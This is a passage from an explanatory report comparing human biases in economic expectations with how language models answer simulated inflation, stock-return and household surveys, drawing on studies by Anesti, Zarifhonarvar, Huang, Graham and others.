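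The series varied in persistence, the share of a movement that lasts into the next period. The table compares the actual persistence with the persistence that people's forecasts implied. The last two columns show the next value that each figure implies for a series that averages zero and whose latest value is 40.

| True persistence | Implied by people's forecasts | Best forecast after 40 | Typical forecast after 40 |
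|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

People noticed that some series were more persistent than others, but they adjusted for it much too little. They forecast well when movements lasted, but when movements were pure noise, they still expected almost half of the latest one to continue. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

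In a separate run, 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science overreacted in a similar way, so lack of statistical training doesn't explain the overreaction. Telling half of them the type of formula behind the series made no visible difference. Overreaction fell when Afrouzi and colleagues drew attention away from the latest value, either by adding a red line at zero or by making people click on the value from ten periods earlier before they could answer. They conclude that the latest value comes to mind most easily and that people use it as a guide to the long-run average as well.

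Outside the laboratory, people know what the numbers stand for, but they still extrapolate from past share prices. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six sources of data on investors' expectations of stock market returns between 1963 and 2011. Expectations were high after the market had risen and low after it had fallen. They were also strongly negatively correlated with the returns that standard financial models predicted.

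The pattern appears across surveys, which largely agree with each other. Their average correlation is 0.43, according to *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023). Expected returns match past returns especially closely in the Gallup poll of investors. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* plots expected returns for the coming year against returns over the past year, and the two lines nearly coincide. Investors also acted on their answers, putting money into share funds when they were optimistic.

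### Lived experience and the weekly shop

A person's idea of normal inflation depends partly on age. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used 57 years of individual answers to the Michigan survey and found that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. Younger people changed their expectations more after an inflation surprise, since recent years make up more of their experience.

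A simplified calculation shows why. If inflation has always been 2% and then reaches 10% for a year, the average over a 25-year-old's lifetime rises by about 0.3 points, and over a 75-year-old's by about 0.1. In this respect, old people resemble a model trained on decades of text about low inflation and a few months of text about a surge. But the 75-year-old may remember the high inflation of the 1970s and so start from a higher figure.

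People also learn about inflation from the prices they see most often. In *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations*, D'Acunto, Malmendier, Ospina and Weber (2021) matched US households' answers about inflation with scanner records of their purchases. Households' expectations followed the price changes in their own groceries. How often a household bought an item mattered more than how much it spent on it, and price rises affected expectations more than equally large price cuts. Prices of goods that the same shop sold but the household did not buy had no such effect.

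The likely size of the distortion depends on how much faster or slower food prices rise than other prices. According to Anesti and colleagues, UK food prices had been rising at 17% a year and prices overall at 9.2% before the Bank of England's February 2023 survey. Food made up just under 10% of the official index. Someone who unconsciously gave it a weight of 30% would have estimated inflation at about 11%. If food prices rose more slowly than others, the same habit would make the estimate too low.

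A shopper who forms a perception this way gives prices the wrong weights, but the prices are at least as recent as last week. A closed-book model may know the official weights exactly but have no recent prices to apply them to.

### Answers that are too high and far apart

In surveys, the public's inflation forecasts vary much more than economists' do. *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2003), by Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers, compared forecasts for 2003 made in December 2002. The middle half of economists expected inflation between 1.5% and 2.5%, while the middle half of the public expected between 0% and 5%. A quarter of the public therefore expected 5% or more, but inflation was about 2%.

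Households' inflation expectations also tend to be too high on average, and one explanation is the extra weight people give to price rises. Given this bias, a survey can look accurate just because inflation has risen to the level people already expected. After the surge of 2021 to 2023, inflation fell back but many people's expectations did not, which widened the gap between them.

Survey results also depend heavily on how the survey is run. In May 2025, with new US tariffs in the news, the median consumer in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise by 6.6% over the next year. The median in the New York Fed's survey for the same month was 3.2%, and official inflation was 2.4%.

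Both surveys aim to represent US households, so the gap of 3.4 points must come largely from differences in their questions and respondents. Michigan asks about "prices in general", which may make people think of the items that have gone up most, while the New York Fed asks about inflation. The New York Fed also surveys the same people for up to a year, and they may start following the news because they expect to be asked again. Michigan moved from telephone interviews to the web in 2024, and by 2025 its Democratic and Republican respondents gave very different answers. Some may have been expressing a view of the government more than estimating prices.

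There is therefore no single figure for what people expect inflation to be.

### Ranges from finance chiefs

Few surveys ask ordinary people for ranges, but a long-running survey that John Graham and Campbell Harvey started at Duke University asks chief financial officers of US companies for them. Respondents give a low figure for the US stock market's return over the next year, where they see a one-in-ten chance that the actual return will be lower, and a high figure, where they see a one-in-ten chance that it will be higher. Together these make an 80% range.

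In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey examined more than 13,300 such forecasts, collected over about ten years. The ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centered correctly, they were a little over a third as wide as they should have been. For a share index whose annual returns have a standard deviation of 16%, a correct 80% range is about 41 percentage points wide, and the forecasters' range would have been about 15.

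The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their ranges contained the actual outcome least often at those times. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to do so for their own companies, about which they presumably knew much more.

The 13,000 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. There were only about 40 outcomes, many of them overlapping, and the 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the period. The same ranges would have done better in a calmer decade, but a shortfall from 80% to 36% is too large to attribute to a single crash.

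### Answers that fit an earlier world

Surveys of general knowledge come closest to testing whether people still believe outdated facts. In 2017 Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of global statistics, organized a test of nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries. The test had 12 questions on topics such as poverty, schooling and vaccination, each with three possible answers. Random guessing would give four right answers on average, but people got about two.

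Many of the wrong answers would once have been correct, or nearly so. In one question, respondents chose between 50, 60 and 70 years for average life expectancy in the world. The correct answer was 70, but 60 would have been close around 1980, when some of the respondents were at school. Like a language model, those respondents may have learned a figure once and never had a reason to replace it.

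Other mistakes don't fit this explanation. Only 7% knew that the share of people in extreme poverty had almost halved over the previous 20 years. One wrong option was that it had almost doubled, which was not true of any recent period, so nobody could have learned it from an old textbook. Hans Rosling, who co-founded Gapminder, wrote in *Factfulness* (2018) that he had first blamed outdated knowledge but later decided that it could not fully explain the mistakes. He put more weight on people's taste for dramatic and gloomy accounts of the world.

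The design of Gapminder's test makes it hard to separate outdated knowledge from pessimism. Gapminder chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and the right answer was nearly always the most cheerful of the three. Most of the trends had been improving for decades, so a person with an outdated view and a person who is simply pessimistic would both score below chance. The test would be more informative if it included worsening trends, for which outdated knowledge would make people too optimistic.

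Open questions that ask for a number would also help, because researchers could look up the year in which each answer was last correct, as the Stanford team did with OLMo 2's answers about prime ministers and prize winners. Outdated knowledge should produce answers that cluster around the years when people were at school, with older respondents giving older figures, while pessimism would produce some answers that were never correct.

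## Models compared with survey respondents

Economists have started asking language models survey questions, usually with an instruction to answer as a particular person would. Most want to know whether a model could supplement surveys, which are slow and expensive. Their results are also relevant to outdated knowledge, because some experiments asked models about months after their training cutoff. In most of the experiments, though, the prompt supplied recent figures or the model could search the web, so they test how a model uses new information more than how it estimates without any.

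### GPT-3.5 takes a British household survey

The Bank of England study by Anesti and colleagues includes the closest thing to a closed-book test. They put questions from the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in September 2021, before UK inflation climbed to its October 2022 peak. The main test copies the February 2023 survey. OpenAI released the tested version of the model in June 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

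The model received a short description of each of about 3,800 real respondents, with details such as age, income, housing, education and region. It then chose from a list of ranges for how much prices had changed over the past 12 months, and answered similar questions about later years. One version of the prompt contained only the description and the questions. Another added recent inflation for four parts of the official index: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for household energy and 5% for everything else.

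The table gives the average answers at a temperature of 0. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one.)

| Inflation | Households | GPT-3.5 without price data | GPT-3.5 with price data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 8.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| One year ahead | 5.1% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Two years ahead | 3.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Five years ahead | 3.9% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

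The official rate for February 2023 was 9.2%, so the model's estimate of 3.2% without price data was 6 points too low. The sample prompt in the paper contains no date, so nothing in it indicated that a surge had begun. But the model doesn't seem to have repeated the last figure it had learned. When Anesti and colleagues asked for that figure directly, it gave 2.0% for July 2021, which was slightly wrong. Average inflation between 1989 and the cutoff was 2.6%, also below the model's estimate. The model was answering as a household, so its estimate may reflect the tendency of households to overstate inflation.

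With the price data, the average answer was 1.6 points too high. Coming that close to the official rate required no knowledge of 2023, because the prompt nearly contained the answer. If each of the four figures counts according to its share of the index, the result is

0.096 × 17 + 0.074 × 9.8 + 0.041 × 88 + 0.789 × 5 = 9.9%

(This differs from 9.2% partly because the supplied figures are averages for the three months before the survey.)

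The model gave food and energy too much weight. When Anesti and colleagues varied one component at a time, each extra point of inflation in food and restaurants raised the model's answer by 0.68 points, four times that component's share of the index. For energy, the response was about three and a half times its share. For everything else, the response matched its share when inflation in that component was above 2%, but the model barely reacted below that level.

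They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each component contributed to the model's answer. For each component, they compared the answers with its rate at the actual value and at zero, repeated this for every combination of the other components, and averaged the differences. Food and restaurants contributed 6.2 points, energy 2.8 and everything else 1.8. Based on their shares of the index, these contributions should have been about 2.4, 3.6 and 3.9 points.

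British households make the same kind of mistake, but apparently a smaller one. Between 2011 and 2021, their average perception of inflation rose by 0.32 points for each point of food and restaurant inflation, about twice that component's share of the price index. The comparison is rough because the household estimate comes from historical data and the model's comes from an experiment. The model's response to food inflation also stopped rising steadily when the rates were as extreme as those of early 2023. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the LLM has no consistent model of how the parts of the index add up.

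The price data made the model's longer-term forecasts worse. A year later, official inflation was down to 3.8%. Without the data, the model had forecast 3.2%, which was closer than the households' 5.1% and much closer than the 6.3% it forecast with the data. This is a single outcome, and any forecast near the long-run average looks good once a surge has ended. But the data also raised the model's five-year forecast by 2.3 points, to 5.4%, even though an 88% rise in energy prices last winter is a poor reason to expect higher inflation in 2028. Households expected inflation to return most of the way to normal.

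### Averages, individuals and random noise

The model's answers had little to do with the people it was playing, which the averages in the table don't show. At a temperature of 0, the correlation between its answer on past inflation and the real respondent's answer was 0.03. The characteristics in the prompt explain only about 11% of the variation in people's answers, so even the best simple rule based on them would have reached a correlation of about 0.33.

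Age accounts for much of what the model missed. Other things equal, people aged 55 to 64 put past inflation 5.0 points higher than people under 25 did, which may reflect their memories of earlier inflation. The model's answers were slightly lower for the older group than for the younger one. On housing, the model was closer to the official statistics than people were. Homeowners with a mortgage faced inflation about 1.5 points lower than council tenants did. The model's answers for these two groups differed by 1.2 points, while people's answers differed by only 0.1.

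The answers also varied too little. Without price data, their standard deviation was 1.75 points, compared with 4.9 for households. Anesti and colleagues fixed this by raising the temperature to 1.5. At that setting, with price data, the model's answers averaged 9.4% and varied almost exactly as much as the households'.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the extra spread is random noise. At the higher temperature, the overall distribution of answers was right, but nearly every simulated person had the wrong combination of answers. Survey respondents who believe inflation has been high also tend to expect it to stay high, with a correlation of 0.43 between the two answers. In the model's answers, the correlation was 0.18 at temperature 0 and only 0.08 at 1.5.

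### Models that have read about high inflation

Anesti and colleagues also asked a series of OpenAI models the question about past inflation without giving them price data, using 200 of the respondents. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released, even among models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021.

They suspect that post-training with human feedback introduced information from after the models' cutoff. This fits the evidence that some models have information about events after their stated cutoff, although newer models may also simulate households differently. Such a leak helps only for a while. A model trained on some discussion of high prices in 2022 would have given better answers in early 2023, then worse ones as inflation fell. In the June 2026 revision of the paper, Anesti and colleagues call the later models "unfit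 for the task" of simulating that survey.

*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) simulated the New York Fed's consumer survey with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, using the characteristics of 7,580 real participants. The models first made closed-book inflation forecasts in the role of a respondent, given only a description of that person. Some models predicted higher inflation than occurred, as US households do. Models whose training data covered more of the high-inflation years tended to predict higher rates.

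Zarifhonarvar compares this to how people's expectations depend on the inflation they have lived through. The parallel is loose, since the seven models also differ in size, developer and post-training, any of which could affect their forecasts. A model trained on text about recent high inflation should also reasonably predict more inflation than one that was not, so a higher forecast is not necessarily a bias.

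Each simulated participant then received one of nine pieces of information, or none, and gave a new forecast. Some were told the current inflation rate, others official projections, and one group got an irrelevant fact about the US population. Statements about where inflation was heading had a particularly clear effect, but its size varied between models. So a user who mentions a forecast in passing could shift one model's estimate much more than another's.

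### Predicting what a household will answer

More recent work tests whether models can predict a person's survey answers, given that person's earlier answers. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) built *HouseholdBench*, a set of 32 tasks from six US surveys, on topics such as spending, earnings, job changes and expected inflation. They compared 13 models with a no-change baseline, which repeats the household's previous answer, and with XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. They trained XGBoost separately on each task.

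On numerical tasks, the best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an average error 12% smaller than the baseline's. GPT-6 Astra's was 8.5% smaller. Most of the open-weight models did about as well as repeating the last answer, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, did 30% worse. XGBoost beat them all, with an error 19% smaller than the baseline's.

No language model clearly beat the baseline at predicting a person's probabilities, such as the chances they gave to different inflation rates. In 27% of these cases, people had repeated their previous answer exactly. Huang and colleagues show that, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gains on the answers that changed were smaller than losses on those that didn't. They conclude that models underestimate how persistent beliefs are. But part of the loss may come from people entering the same round numbers again, since a model that expects even a small change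 loses to the baseline every time they do.

The models also overestimated how strongly people would respond to some events. For one question, households estimated what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median answer was 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. According to economic theory, people should spend most of a permanent rise, which may have pulled the models' predictions towards the textbook answer.

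On yes-or-no outcomes and other categories, the models seem to err in the opposite direction, but this is not clearly a bias. In one task, only half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the same three models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. If staying unemployed is the most likely outcome for almost every worker, a model that must name one outcome per worker should choose it almost every time. Asking for probabilities would show whether the models underestimate how many people find work.

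Huang and colleagues compared results before and after the models' cutoffs. They set aside all records released after 16 February 2026, a date later than most of the models' cutoffs. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so they made a further comparison using 454 records released from July onwards. They found no large, systematic change in performance on numerical tasks.

This is good evidence that the models had not memorized the answers, but very weak evidence that they cope with outdated knowledge. Every prompt gave the last four quarters of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and their five-year averages. A model with no knowledge of 2026 could infer the state of the economy from these figures and the household's habits from that household's earlier answers. Running the same tasks with only the date in place of the economic figures would show how much the models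 depend on those figures.

### Simulated finance chiefs

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to play the finance chiefs of public companies who had answered the Duke survey. For each of 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025, the prompt described the company, gave a date and asked for the executive's optimism about the US economy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model could search the web but was told to use nothing from after that date. It also saw any earlier answers from the same executive.

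The model's scores explained 27% of the variation in the real scores, mostly because of the earlier answers. In a comparison of prompts on the same set of people, the company's profile and web search together explained about 10% of the variation, the earlier answers alone explained 31%, and everything together explained 38%.

Without earlier answers, the simulated executives were also too alike. Among people answering for the first time, the model's scores in a given quarter were spread only about 25% as widely as the real ones, compared with 90% for people who had answered before. A model given only someone's job and employer apparently produces something close to the typical answer for that date, much as GPT-3.5 did with its simulated households.

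Graham and colleagues tried to rule out hindsight. Nobody had published the individual answers, so the model can't have memorized them. It could have read the survey's published averages, but it also told apart executives who answered in the same quarter, and the averages would not have helped with that. The researchers also point to the survey of early 2020, for which the cutoff date was 14 February. The model's optimism did not fall ahead of the pandemic.

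The 2020 result is only mildly reassuring. It covers one quarter, and the prompt included an instruction to treat a person's earlier answers as a strong guide, which would have kept the model's scores up anyway. Instructions to ignore later knowledge failed badly in the experiments by Eliseev and Seleznev and by Li and colleagues. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out indirect leaks and suggest running the test live alongside future surveys.

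### Models that can read the news

Survey respondents have had the chance to hear recent news, so the fairest comparison may be with a model that also has access to it.

Bybee made an early comparison in 2023, using a version of GPT-3.5. He gave the model 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines for each month from 1984 to 2021 and asked whether each would raise or lower share prices, inflation and other quantities. Over three-month windows, the balance of its answers on share prices had an average correlation of 0.47 with two surveys of expected stock returns, about as high as the correlation between such surveys. Like investors' expectations, the model's answers were more optimistic after the market had risen, and lower returns tended to follow more optimistic answers.

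The results held up on headlines from after the training cutoff. From September 2021 to March 2023, the correlation with a weekly survey of investors was 0.46, so memorized outcomes can't explain the match. The headlines themselves might explain it. Newspapers report when investors are gloomy, so a model that summarizes the tone of the news will give answers similar to theirs without forming expectations the way they do.

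Bybee also reports that the model's expectations reproduce the underreaction of professional forecasters, but the test is indirect. When the model rated the news as good for a quantity, the professionals' forecasts of that quantity tended to be too low, which is evidence that the professionals had not fully taken the news into account. The test doesn't show that the model underreacts, because the model produced no numerical forecasts whose errors could be measured.

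*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, newer models that can search for news themselves. From December 2025 to May 2026, the models estimated 16 US economic indicators every hour in the weeks before each official release. Economists call such an estimate of a current or just-ended period a nowcast. The models gave their own estimates instead of playing a survey respondent, and they could not remember or look up the official figures, which did not exist yet.

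The main score measures how well a model's nowcasts would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. It gives more weight to indicators whose surprises usually move share prices more. A score of 0 matches the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists, and a score of 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively tying with the consensus, and the other three models scored below 0.

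A model that copied the consensus would also score exactly 0, but Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it. Despite the tie, performance differed greatly between indicators. GPT-5 did better than the consensus on production. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. These models therefore did relatively badly on inflation, the focus of most research on people's expectations.

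GPT-5's nowcast of inflation for March 2026 stayed around 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% within hours and stayed close to the figure released on 10 April. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to a report on fuel stocks and to central bank minutes that came out that day, but they made the link afterwards, and other news could have contributed. Households that follow the news only occasionally would have taken far longer to respond.

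A quick response can also be too large. In a follow-up from July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.97 times each indicator's usual surprise. The official figures differed from the consensus by only 0.62, and the model got the direction right 38% of the time. A team of agents based on the same model, in which one did the research and another checked it, differed by 0.26 and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team scored 0.020, slightly better than the consensus, while the model alone scored −0.080. Two months of releases is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the single model's forecasts differed too much from the economists' consensus.

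### What a match with people can mean

In the survey simulations, the model predicts what someone else would answer, and its own estimate may be different. When Anesti and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly for UK inflation in February 2023 and invited it to guess, it declined and recommended the Office for National Statistics. When it played a household at a temperature of 0, it gave an answer every time. A model might also correctly report that inflation is 3% when asked directly, and correctly predict that a household would answer 5%. The better a model predicts households' answers, the less those answers reveal about what it would tell a user who wants the real figure.

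A researcher could test whether a model shares households' bias or has only learned about it by asking the model for a given month's official rate and for a typical household's estimate of that rate. If both answers are too high by the same amount, the model probably shares the bias. If only the household estimate is too high, the model has learned about the bias.

GPT-3.5 could easily have learned how households answer from the survey results in its training text. It could describe the Inflation Attitudes Survey and named the May 2021 release as the latest it had information on. The February 2023 results can't have been in its training text, but it could have learned from earlier ones that households usually overestimate inflation slightly. That would be enough to produce some of the likeness between its answers and theirs.

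Predicting people's answers also doesn't require thinking as they do. XGBoost made the best predictions in the tests by Huang and colleagues, though it isn't a model of the human mind. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest language model in those tests, did about as well as the top performers on the ordinary numerical tasks after the researchers trained it on about 100,000 household records and averaged 16 of its predictions.

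People and language models can also give the same average estimate for different reasons. Suppose inflation rises from 2% to 6% and stays there, and a random quarter of the population learns of this every three months, as in the model by Mankiw and Reis. After three months, the average belief is 3%. A closed-book language model whose training data ends before the rise might also answer 3%, because it starts from 2% and allows for some chance of an increase. A researcher who compared only the averages that month would conclude that the language model updates as slowly as people do.

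A model that answers 3% would differ from that population in three ways. Its answers would cluster around 3%, whereas a quarter of the population thinks the rate is 6% and the rest still think it is 2%. Three months later, the population's average would be 3.75%, and after a year 4.7%, but the same model would still answer 3%. The model would also probably change its answer at once if the prompt included the new rate. GPT-3.5 raised its answer by 7.6 points when given the price data, although 6 points would have been enough.

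The remedies also differ. Publicity might reach people who missed the news, but a closed-book model needs the new figure in its prompt, a search tool or newer training data. Both people and models must judge how much a quantity may have changed since their information was current, and the survey simulations hardly test that.

The table marks which human patterns also appear in models. It treats answers from memory separately from answers given with a search tool or with current data or past values in the prompt, because the evidence for the two is so different.

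| Pattern in people | Models answering from memory | Models with data or search | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow updating | Untested for figures | Absent in most tests | Models often give an older name although they know the newer one. With new data, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved too far. |
| Extrapolation | Untested | Mixed | GPT-4o favored recent winners among shares more than people did, but some large models forecast artificial series well one period ahead. |
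| Salience | Untested | Shared, in one old model | GPT-3.5 gave food prices about four times their proper weight, according to Anesti and colleagues. |
| Upward bias on inflation | Mixed | Shared, in one old model | Some of the models tested by Zarifhonarvar forecast too high. GPT-3.5 was too low for February 2023 without price data and too high with it. |
| Wide disagreement | Absent in one old model | Mixed | Simulated finance chiefs differed almost as much as real ones if the model saw their earlier answers, and far too little if it did not, as Graham and colleagues found. |
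| Narrow ranges | Shared | Mixed | Ranges were too narrow from memory and with search, but nearly right when GPT-4o saw a share's past returns. |
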